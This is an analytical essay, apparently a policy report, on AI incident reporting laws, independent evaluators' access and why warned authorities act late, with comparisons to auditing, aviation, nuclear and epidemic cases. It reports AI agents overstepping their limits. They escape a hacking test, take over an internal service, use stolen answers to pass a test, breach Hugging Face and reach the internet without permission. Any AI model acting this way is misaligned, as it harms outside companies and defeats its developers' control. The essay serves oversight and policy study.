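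An outside evaluator's request for data can expose gaps in a developer's own checks before the evaluator starts work. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity and found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff gathering transcripts for METR found a set that this search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

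### Six days at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face attack. They took no payment. Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI arranged conversations with staff and supplied about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning.

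The outside investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited them to studying how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident, although the company has since described related activity that began in May and continued after 13 July. OpenAI used the findings in its own report, which the investigators did not check or see before publication.

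Greenblatt called the access "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations. Cotra was also fairly satisfied, and thought a careful reader of the report could interpret the evidence about as well as its authors, even though they had not published their prompts or code. Both took part, so their approval is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be. But the transcripts let them study the models' behavior directly, which few evaluators had been able to do before.

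The investigation's scope is harder to defend. METR published its report on 26 August, and OpenAI restarted its largest training run two days later. The investigators could not have judged whether the restart was safe, because their investigation did not cover the repairs. A longer investigation with the same scope would still have missed the gap that let another agent escape in September, because nobody had asked the investigators to look there.

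### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators on a short visit depend on employees to tell them where to look, so the dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, matters beyond the company.

OpenAI first commented on 1 October 2026. In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, a spokesperson said that an investigation had confirmed the breach and that the three had broken "the trust essential to our work". The researchers then wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak, one of the three, was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job and said that he had received no further details.

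Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not specify what information the three had mishandled or address Korbak's account of METR's role.

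The two accounts could both be true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something that company rules forbid, and a company can enforce those rules selectively against inconvenient people. Without the details, outsiders can't tell which happened here. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because the remaining staff still don't know what they may safely tell METR. A written list of permitted disclosures, agreed before the evaluator arrives, would protect staff and the company's secrets.

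### The record of financial auditors

Auditors have done a similar job for decades, and researchers can compare their warnings with what later happened to the companies. In the United States, an auditor must consider whether there is substantial doubt that a company can stay in business for about a year. If there is, the report must include a going-concern warning.

*Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty* (Carson, Fargher and colleagues, 2013) reviews research on auditors' warnings that a company may not be able to stay in business. Roughly 40% to 50% of American companies that went bankrupt had received no such warning in their last audit report. Of the companies that did receive one, 80% to 90% did not fail in the following year.

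At the midpoints of both ranges, auditors would have issued warnings for 55 of every 100 companies that failed. Since only 15% of warned companies fail within the year, those 55 correct warnings imply about 370 warnings in total, of which about 310 were false alarms. The auditors missed nearly half of the failures and issued more than five false alarms for every correct warning.

"False alarm" is slightly unfair, because an auditor who expresses substantial doubt is not predicting bankruptcy, and the warning may prompt a company to raise the money that saves it. But auditors can also miss severe failures. KPMG signed the accounts of Carillion, a British construction company, in March 2017 without a going-concern warning. Carillion announced write-downs of £845 million that July and went into liquidation the following January. KPMG had audited it for 19 years and had earned £29 million from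 the work.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found in 2002 no link between the size of the fees a client pays its auditor and the auditor's willingness to give a warning. Clive Lennox found in 2000 that British companies got more favourable opinions through their decisions to keep or replace their auditors. The client's freedom to choose its auditor may therefore matter more than the fee. METR took no payment for its work at OpenAI or its test of Mythos 5.1, so fees are hardly a concern there, but a developer can still decline to invite a severe evaluator back.

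Limited access is a worse problem for AI evaluators than for auditors. Auditors also work from samples and rely on what managers tell them, but American law forbids a listed company's officers to mislead its auditor. The company can replace the auditor, but it must have an audit. METR has no comparable right to examine an AI developer.

Auditors also have a reason to stay silent that AI evaluators mostly lack. A going-concern warning can scare lenders into withdrawing their money and so cause the failure it warns of, although studies disagree about how often this happens. A warning about a dangerous model usually reduces the danger if anyone acts on it. The exception is a warning detailed enough to help attackers, but that is a good reason to redact the details, not to withhold the verdict.

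Auditors can also respond to pressure. Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama found in 2005 that auditors were more likely to warn before a bankruptcy after December 2001, when the energy company Enron had just collapsed and its auditor was in disgrace. AI evaluators might likewise become more willing to warn after a disaster. But they cannot learn from hundreds of failures a year, as auditors can, and the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that an evaluator was right to call the risk low.

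## Incident reports and their deadlines

Most outside evaluators see a developer's models for only a few days or weeks. The rest of the time, governments mostly rely on the developer to tell them when something has gone wrong, so their safety plans depend on developers, whose own plans may depend on governments. Several laws now require developers to send an authority an incident report, by a set deadline, when an AI model has caused harm or escaped control.

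### Alerts and explanations

An incident report can help people respond to a danger that is still spreading. If a model has broken into a hospital's network, the hospital needs to know within hours, and a message giving the time, the affected machines and a phone number is enough to start with. A report can also help other companies avoid the same failure, but for that they need to know what caused it, what the staff noticed beforehand and why the safeguards failed. Finding this out takes weeks, and a wrong explanation sent on the second day could lead people to fix the wrong thing.

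A single deadline for incident reports can't suit both warning people and explaining what happened. If a law requires a full explanation within a day, the company will send guesses, but with two weeks allowed for everything, a hospital that needs the warning will get it far too late.

A company may also delay reporting an incident until it has finished investigating it. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation.

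Arnold and Llerena (2026) suggest in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that where rapid reporting would interfere with containing an incident, the law could require only a simple notice at first and a thorough report later.

### What the laws require

The table covers the main duties in Europe, California and New York. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

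| Rule | What counts | When the clock starts | Deadline | Who must hear | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" | Not stated | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No set duty |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | When the developer learns that its model was involved | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same | No set duty |
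| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | Discovery | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Review the report, and publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
| California, SB 53, urgent cases | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery of that risk | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police | No set duty |
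| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | A critical safety incident | When the developer learns of the incident, or of facts that make it reasonable to believe one has occurred | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Publish an annual report |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027 and allows 72 hours. Arnold and Llerena point out that all three states define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", outside a test designed to elicit such deception.

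The European definition also concentrates on harm. It covers deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has widely criticised the terms as vague or undefined.

The Code of Practice doesn't set its deadlines by how serious the harm is. A developer has ten days to report a death but only two to report that its model has disrupted a power grid, presumably because engineers may still be able to limit the disruption. After this first report, which serves as an alert, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report explaining the incident within 60 days after that.

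California's combination of a long deadline and a short report is harder to defend. A company has 15 days to send a report that only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Someone could write this in an afternoon. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. But a short description provides little evidence, and 15 days is slow for an alert.

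Neither California nor the EU sets a deadline for the recipient of an incident report on an advanced model to act on it. EU law does set one for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report on such a system. The Commission's aims for that article include early detection of risks and swift intervention, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*.

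### When the clock starts

All the numerical deadlines in the table start when the developer learns of an incident, so they don't limit how long detection can take. Slow detection caused most of the delay over the Philadelphia tip. Anthropic didn't discover a January case of unauthorised access until August, so even a 24-hour rule would have produced a report seven months after the access.

Data breaches show the same pattern. The security firm Redscan studied 182 breaches that companies reported to the British regulator in the year to April 2018. On average, the companies took 60 days to discover a breach and another 21 to report it. Since May 2018, the EU's data protection law has required organisations to report most breaches within 72 hours of becoming aware of them, where feasible. If every company in Redscan's sample had taken three days to report, the average total would have fallen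 by about 22%, from 81 days to 63. Compliance since the law took effect is hard to measure because regulators can count late reports but not unreported breaches.

A deadline that runs from discovery also gives companies a slight incentive not to look for incidents. Regulators can reduce this problem by treating what any part of a company knows as known to the whole company. In December 2020 the Irish data protection regulator fined Twitter €450,000 over a breach that its Irish subsidiary had reported one day after learning of it. Staff at the American parent company had recognised the problem by 3 January 2019 but, because of a procedural mistake, did not tell the subsidiary's data protection officer until 7 January. The regulator decided that the subsidiary should have known by 3 January and that its report was therefore late.

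A law could also limit detection time by requiring regular searches. If a developer had to check its models' activity every seven days and report within three days of finding an incident, an authority would learn of any incident the search caught no more than ten days after it happened. But a search can miss incidents. Anthropic missed its January case when it first searched its transcripts in July.

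### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal test of their hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
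|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent communicating with others and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | After a security alert, OpenAI's staff trace unauthorised activity to the hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigates an outage and finds that agents have taken control of an internal service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
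| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 13–16 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate activity in its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
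| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

Hugging Face announced on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", without giving an exact date, so detection took between two and five days. OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to realise that its own models were responsible.

On 17 July, before either company knew that OpenAI's models were behind the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the breach. Hugging Face had announced the attack five days before OpenAI did, without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies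 say*.

OpenAI also told the European Commission, although the exact date is uncertain. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before the incidents became public. If so, the Commission knew of OpenAI's by 21 July, at most about a day after OpenAI made the connection.

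OpenAI was quick if the time is counted from 20 July. A 72-hour deadline would then have expired on 23 July, the Code's five-day deadline on 25 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. Counted from the alert of 27 June, the same deadlines would have expired on 30 June, 2 July and 12 July. The first two of these dates are more than a week before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

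None of the rules clearly required a report in June, because the known activity was inside OpenAI's network and had harmed no one outside it. An authority that received one might have done nothing, or it might have asked why the test was still running. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that decisions such as when to stop testing shape a model's safety, yet developers don't have to disclose them. The public knows about the June decision only because OpenAI included it in its report. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI developers, so that the Office would rely less on what those companies choose to report.

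Arnold and Llerena suggest that incidents like this one may allow a relaxed reporting timeline. That seems right for explaining an incident but not for alerting others to it. Hugging Face spent several days repairing its systems without knowing who had attacked them or whether the attacker was still active. Between 13 and 19 July, OpenAI's agents were in fact gaining access to more of OpenAI's own network.

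### Whether OpenAI had to report it

California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies how governments and companies should manage AI. The breach caused no deaths or injuries and limited financial damage, so only the reporting category for deceptive models could have applied.

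Arnold and Llerena examined each part of that category in July. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. That might count as deceiving their developer, or they might simply have used every available means to solve the task. The exception for deliberate tests arguably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to elicit an attack on a real company. An increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest part to establish, because the breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

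OpenAI's later account makes it easier to argue that risk increased. In August the company called the incident a "warning shot" and said that capable agents could now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human had directed. California's officials did not have to accept that description, but a law meant to generate evidence about AI risks is working poorly if it doesn't cover an event that the developer itself describes this way.

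Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that the definition requires knowledge only an investigation can provide. A company may need to study an incident for weeks before it knows whether a model was being deceptive or what its behaviour implies about future risks. They argue that reporting should depend instead on whether an event is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in a dangerous field or reveals a safety failure.

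The European dispute is about whether the AI Act covers testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on models before they go on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Lawyers quoted in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) also think the exemption puts testing outside the Act.

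The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026), a legal news service, reports that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a contained test. A sensible reading is that a test stops being contained once the model is operating on another company's servers. However, the legislators were probably thinking of tests that a company deliberately conducts in the real world.

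The stronger reply is that an exemption for testing before a model goes on sale doesn't naturally cover a model already on sale. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already a product available in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. OpenAI could answer that it tested a version with fewer safeguards than the product, and that an unreleased research model did most of the damage. But OpenAI's own report confirms that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the intrusion.

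Even if the Act applied, the breach was reportable only if it counted as a serious incident. Fischer and Presta doubt that it did, because it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure and did no serious harm to property. The Commission's non-binding guidelines include cybersecurity breaches. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also includes them explicitly, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code's commitments cover a model's entire lifecycle.

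OpenAI was probably required to report the incident to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the research model had acted alone, the case for a duty to report would be much weaker, although Hugging Face would have suffered nearly the same damage. Either way, the Office could not yet have fined OpenAI in July.

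### Incidents that developers did not report

OpenAI gave prompt notice about Hugging Face, but it does not seem to do so as a general practice. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

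OpenAI also did not report that its agents had turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv suggests that the company may interpret "serious incidents" rather narrowly, and notes that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be. A developer that interprets the term this way would report a breach that is already in the news but omit smaller events that might have given warning of it.

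Other companies have also been slow. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. They conclude that none of the known escapes has clearly met the state laws' definition of an incident that must be reported. A shorter deadline would therefore not have changed whether these laws required a report.

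### The October guidance

In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published a broader definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The document is meant for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. CISA is responsible for protecting civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.

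The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. It need not affect anyone outside the company. An action that an attacker tricked an agent into taking doesn't count, because the attacker instructed it. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

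The Hugging Face breach was clearly a control incident under this definition. So was the activity that OpenAI's staff noticed on 27 June, even though it had not yet affected another company. NSA describes the concept more narrowly in its press release of 20 October, which mentions significant actions "with real-world impacts". A company that read only the press release could conclude that the June activity didn't count.

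Three of the ten recommended practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The guidance also recommends that companies set criteria for recognising and scoring incidents, and open channels for outsiders to report them. If Hugging Face had known which company's agents had attacked it, such a channel would have let it report the attack to that company.

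All ten practices are voluntary, so no company has to follow the broad definition. The mandatory state laws in the US use a narrow one. Fischer and Presta, writing on 30 November, found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such escapes.

The White House task force that Hoefer describes took a stricter position in October, saying that developers must disclose incidents immediately. This requirement suits an alert and removes the temptation to use up a 15-day allowance, but it gives developers too little time for an explanation. It also doesn't specify whether the duty begins when an engineer sees something odd or when the company's lawyers agree on what happened. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach within about a day of recognising it, but eight weeks after one of its teams first saw agents misbehaving.

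### GovAI's recommendations and the objections

GovAI published seven recommendations in September 2026. It wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. With both changes, the rules would have covered OpenAI's June alert. GovAI also wants independent investigations of incidents and near misses that are serious enough. METR and Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face breach, but only because OpenAI invited them, and on terms OpenAI had agreed to.

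GovAI's recommendation on attribution, the ability to trace an agent to the company running it, could save a lot of time. Hugging Face detected the intrusion between 13 and 16 July but didn't learn who was responsible until 20 July. If it had been able to identify the agents' operator at once, it could have called OpenAI four to seven days earlier. A malicious operator would remove any identifying mark, so attribution would help mainly with accidents.

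GovAI says developers should also have to preserve specified data. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected service in early July, it cleared the messages the agents had been leaving for one another. OpenAI had kept a copy of the service's storage, but a company in a hurry might not, and investigators would then have little to study.

GovAI's remaining recommendations concern what happens after a report. Developers would have to plan how to fix failures, someone would check the fixes, and other developers would learn the lessons. GovAI also recommends trying out safe harbours, which would protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports a similar proposal from METR, which wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

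GovAI proposes safe harbours to answer the objection that a report gives opponents evidence to use in court. The legal danger may be smaller than companies fear. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US hacking law requires proof of intentional access, so companies mostly aren't liable under it when an agent acts by itself. A victim could still sue for negligence, and a safe harbour that blocked such suits would remove one of the few financial reasons to contain an agent properly. A safer approach would protect reports of near misses, where nobody has suffered a loss, and leave victims' claims intact.

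Candour can also hurt a company in other ways. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting is largely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. According to the Euronews report that Constantin cites, OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which the Office judged insufficient, and it sent formal requests for more. The Office may have been right to ask, but a secretive company could conclude that it is better to say nothing. Mandatory reporting reduces this disadvantage because all companies have to disclose the same things.

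Another objection is that near misses would overwhelm whoever receives them, but this depends heavily on how a near miss is defined. If one in a million of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched contained a near miss, the company would have 481 to report, and one official could screen them in about six weeks at half an hour each. At one in 10,000, there would be about 48,000, which would occupy 14 people for a year. That is more than a third of the EU AI Office's evaluation unit. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and aggregate their reports, which would help, as would the severity scores in the American guidance.

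Secrecy is the most difficult objection because some secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how a model escaped could help attackers and may contain trade secrets. California exempts incident reports from its public records law for such reasons. But Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws also restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, so a warning that matters for national security could stay with a state agency that has little authority.

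A developer can report different facts about an incident to different parties at different times. On 6 July OpenAI told the affected software's maker about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had used, and published a technical account seven weeks later. The maker needed the details to repair the product. A regulator would have needed to know that agents had taken control of an internal service, and could have learned that without any technical description.

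### Confidential reports in aviation

American aviation began collecting reports of near misses after a crash that an earlier warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

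The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to the database, and they alert the FAA and others to hazards.

If pilots report an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licence for it, even if it learns of the violation in another way. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and a pilot with a recent violation can't use it. This gives pilots a reason to report quickly, even though there is no fine for reporting late. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

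An AI version would offer less anonymity. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and anyone reading about hundreds of agents attacking a dataset platform would guess which company was involved. The aviation reports also come mainly from individuals rather than companies, so the closest equivalent would be a confidential channel for engineers, who may see a near miss months before their managers recognise it. After the dismissals at OpenAI, engineers might well want that protection before using it.

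Aviation reports are useful for discovering that a problem exists, but they cannot show how common it is, because people choose whether to send them. They are little help in an emergency, since an analyst may not read a report until days after the event.

### Early notification after Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected radioactive material from the accident. The announcement came almost 68 hours after the explosion, which would have met a 72-hour deadline but was much too late for people deciding whether to keep children indoors.

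Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it entered into force a month later. A state must "forthwith" notify the countries that an accident may affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. The convention sets no deadline in hours. The state sends further information as it learns more, so it can give notice before it can explain the accident. The convention also applies when a release is likely but has not yet happened.

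Unlike the AI laws, the convention requires the organisation that receives the notice to act urgently. The agency must immediately inform its member states and other states that may be affected, and promptly give further details to those that ask. California's Office of Emergency Services is allowed to share a report of an AI incident with the federal government, but is not required to.

The convention's weakness is that the state responsible for an accident judges whether to report it. The duty applies only if a release could matter for radiological safety in another country. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. A 2019 study by Olivier Masson and colleagues traced it to the southern Urals and pointed to the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The amounts that reached most of Europe were too small to endanger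 health, so a state could have argued that it had no duty to notify anyone.

Europeans at least knew something had happened, because their own instruments detected it. AI has no comparable monitoring network. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but independent researchers took about four months to reveal the activity at RubyGems.

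## Why warned authorities act late

A government can receive an incident report within hours and still take months to act on it. In such cases, most of the delay comes from the decision stage, so a shorter reporting deadline would do little to reduce it.

Authorities may fail to prevent a harm because they did not know of the danger, or because they knew and did not act. The Philadelphia police heard about the false tip 81 days after Claude submitted it, so they could hardly have responded sooner. OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June that agents in a hacking test were doing things nobody had authorised, and advised that the test need not stop. Better monitoring would have helped the police, but OpenAI's monitoring had already detected the problem. Determining which kind of failure occurred requires establishing what each party knew and when, and which of them had the power to act.

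### Betts on who makes the mistake

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) argued that when a military attack surprises a country, its leaders usually make the worst mistakes, rather than the people who collect information. Leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. Evidence of an enemy's plans is nearly always ambiguous, and leaders interpret it to fit what they already believe. They are also short of time. Even as a junior member of the US National Security Council's staff, a job he held briefly, Betts never had time to read all the relevant analyses.

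Betts therefore doubted that reorganising intelligence agencies would help much, and thought that most remedies created new problems. If analysts always report the worst case, for instance, leaders learn to ignore them. Israel's commanders thought an Arab attack was more likely in May 1973 than they did that October. None came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility for taking the threat seriously. In October he was right, but he could not persuade his colleagues.

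This example also counts somewhat against Betts, because Elazar was a commander and the people who wrongly played down the danger in October were intelligence officers. Betts accepted that analysis and decision influence each other, which makes it harder to blame one group.

Another objection is that many warnings are too vague to act on. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Dahl compared successful attacks with ones the authorities prevented. He found that prevention required both precise, tactical intelligence and leaders willing to listen. According to Air University Press's account of the book, the Americans at Pearl Harbor had neither. An admiral who is warned only that Japan may attack somewhere in the Pacific still doesn't know what to do on a given day. If Dahl is right, some leaders who seem to have ignored a warning never received one precise enough to act on.

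Hindsight also makes leaders look worse than they were, because after an attack everyone knows which of the many reports was true. Betts retells a joke about a British official who denied every year from 1903 to 1950 that war was coming, and was "only wrong twice". The official's forecasts were right about 96% of the time but gave no warning of either war. People keep dismissing warnings because doing so is usually correct.

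These objections don't refute a weaker version of Betts's claim, that decision makers can fail even when they have good information. Researchers have to examine each case to determine whether this happened.

### Ebola in 2014

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, announced on 23 March 2014 that Guinea had notified it of an Ebola outbreak. Laboratories had confirmed the virus, and Guinea had counted 49 cases and 29 deaths. Guinea's government could isolate patients but had few doctors and no experience of the disease. WHO could send experts, and its director-general, Margaret Chan, could declare an international emergency to alert other governments that the danger concerned them too, though a declaration brings no money by itself.

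On 31 March Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity treating patients, called the Ebola outbreak in Guinea unprecedented. A WHO spokesman replied the next day that it was still relatively small. This view was reasonable at the time, since earlier Ebola outbreaks had ended within months. New cases in Guinea did fall in late April, but by the end of May the virus had reached Sierra Leone and cases were rising again.

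Associated Press reporters later obtained documents showing that senior WHO officials discussed in early June whether to declare an emergency. The officials worried that a declaration might anger the affected countries, damage their economies or disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. On 21 June, MSF said the epidemic was out of control, with patients in more than 60 places. MSF could treat people and warn the public, but only Chan could declare an emergency.

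Chan declared an emergency on 8 August, 138 days after WHO announced the outbreak and 48 days after MSF's June warning. Reported cases had roughly tripled since that warning, to more than 1,700. A passenger had carried the virus to Lagos, and two American aid workers had fallen ill. The United States did not announce a large military deployment to help until 16 September, so the late declaration accounts for only part of the delay. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

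An independent panel concluded in 2015 that WHO's delay in declaring the 2014 Ebola emergency was unjustifiable. That judgment seems too harsh for April, when the outbreak appeared to be shrinking. By June, WHO had the information it needed and was discussing how others would view a declaration.

### COVID-19 and February 2020

WHO learned on 31 December 2019 of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China. On 20 January 2020, Chinese officials confirmed that the new virus was passing between people. WHO's emergency committee, which advises the director-general, met on 22 and 23 January, when China had reported 557 cases. Its members disagreed, and several thought it was too early to declare an emergency. They met again on 30 January, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one that day. By then China had reported more than 7,700 cases. Eighteen other countries had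 reported fewer than 100 cases in total and no deaths.

From then on, national governments had the warning and the power to act. They could have bought protective equipment, expanded testing and traced contacts while their own case numbers were small, but most of them waited. On 11 March, 41 days after the declaration, Tedros described the outbreak as a pandemic, with about 118,000 cases in 114 countries. The term had no legal force, but many governments introduced strict measures only in the days afterwards.

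The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response reported in May 2021 that the WHO's emergency committee could have recommended declaring a COVID-19 emergency a week earlier than it did, at its previous meeting in January 2020. The panel also called February "a lost month". The delay in February probably mattered more than the one in January, since governments that ignored the declaration for five weeks would probably have ignored an earlier one for six weeks.

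### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly. On 7 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if this happened. Boeing began work on new software. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX in the United States at any time, and other regulators could have done so in their own countries.

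FAA analysts estimated on 3 December 2018 that without a fix, the fault would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and European regulators did the same on 12 March, when the FAA still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The FAA grounded it on 13 March, 100 days after the internal estimate.

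The estimate of fifteen crashes covered several decades and a fleet that would grow to about 4,800 aircraft, but fewer than 400 were flying that winter. It implied only about a 1% chance of another accident in the 97 days between the estimate and the Ethiopian crash. Waiting a few months for a repair could therefore look tolerable, even though fifteen crashes sounds like an overwhelming reason to act at once.

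The analysis was weak because it assumed that 99 crews in 100 would handle the fault correctly. Only two crews had faced it so far. The first saved the aircraft with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, and the second, a day later, was the crew of the Lion Air flight that crashed. Neither had the November instructions, so later crews could plausibly do better, but 99% was an optimistic figure to rely on for passengers' safety.

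### What held them back

A demand for proof explains the FAA's delay well. The agency wanted evidence linking the two crashes, and it grounded the aircraft when satellite data and wreckage provided that evidence. The same demand may explain why the WHO committee hesitated in January 2020, but not why governments failed to act in February, when there was plenty of evidence. It explains little of the delay over Ebola, because laboratories had identified the virus before WHO announced the outbreak.

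Waiting for proof is also risky because proof tends to come late. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* explains that in military planning, unambiguous warning is supposed to arrive only in the final days before a war. A leader who insists on it will therefore have little time left to decide.

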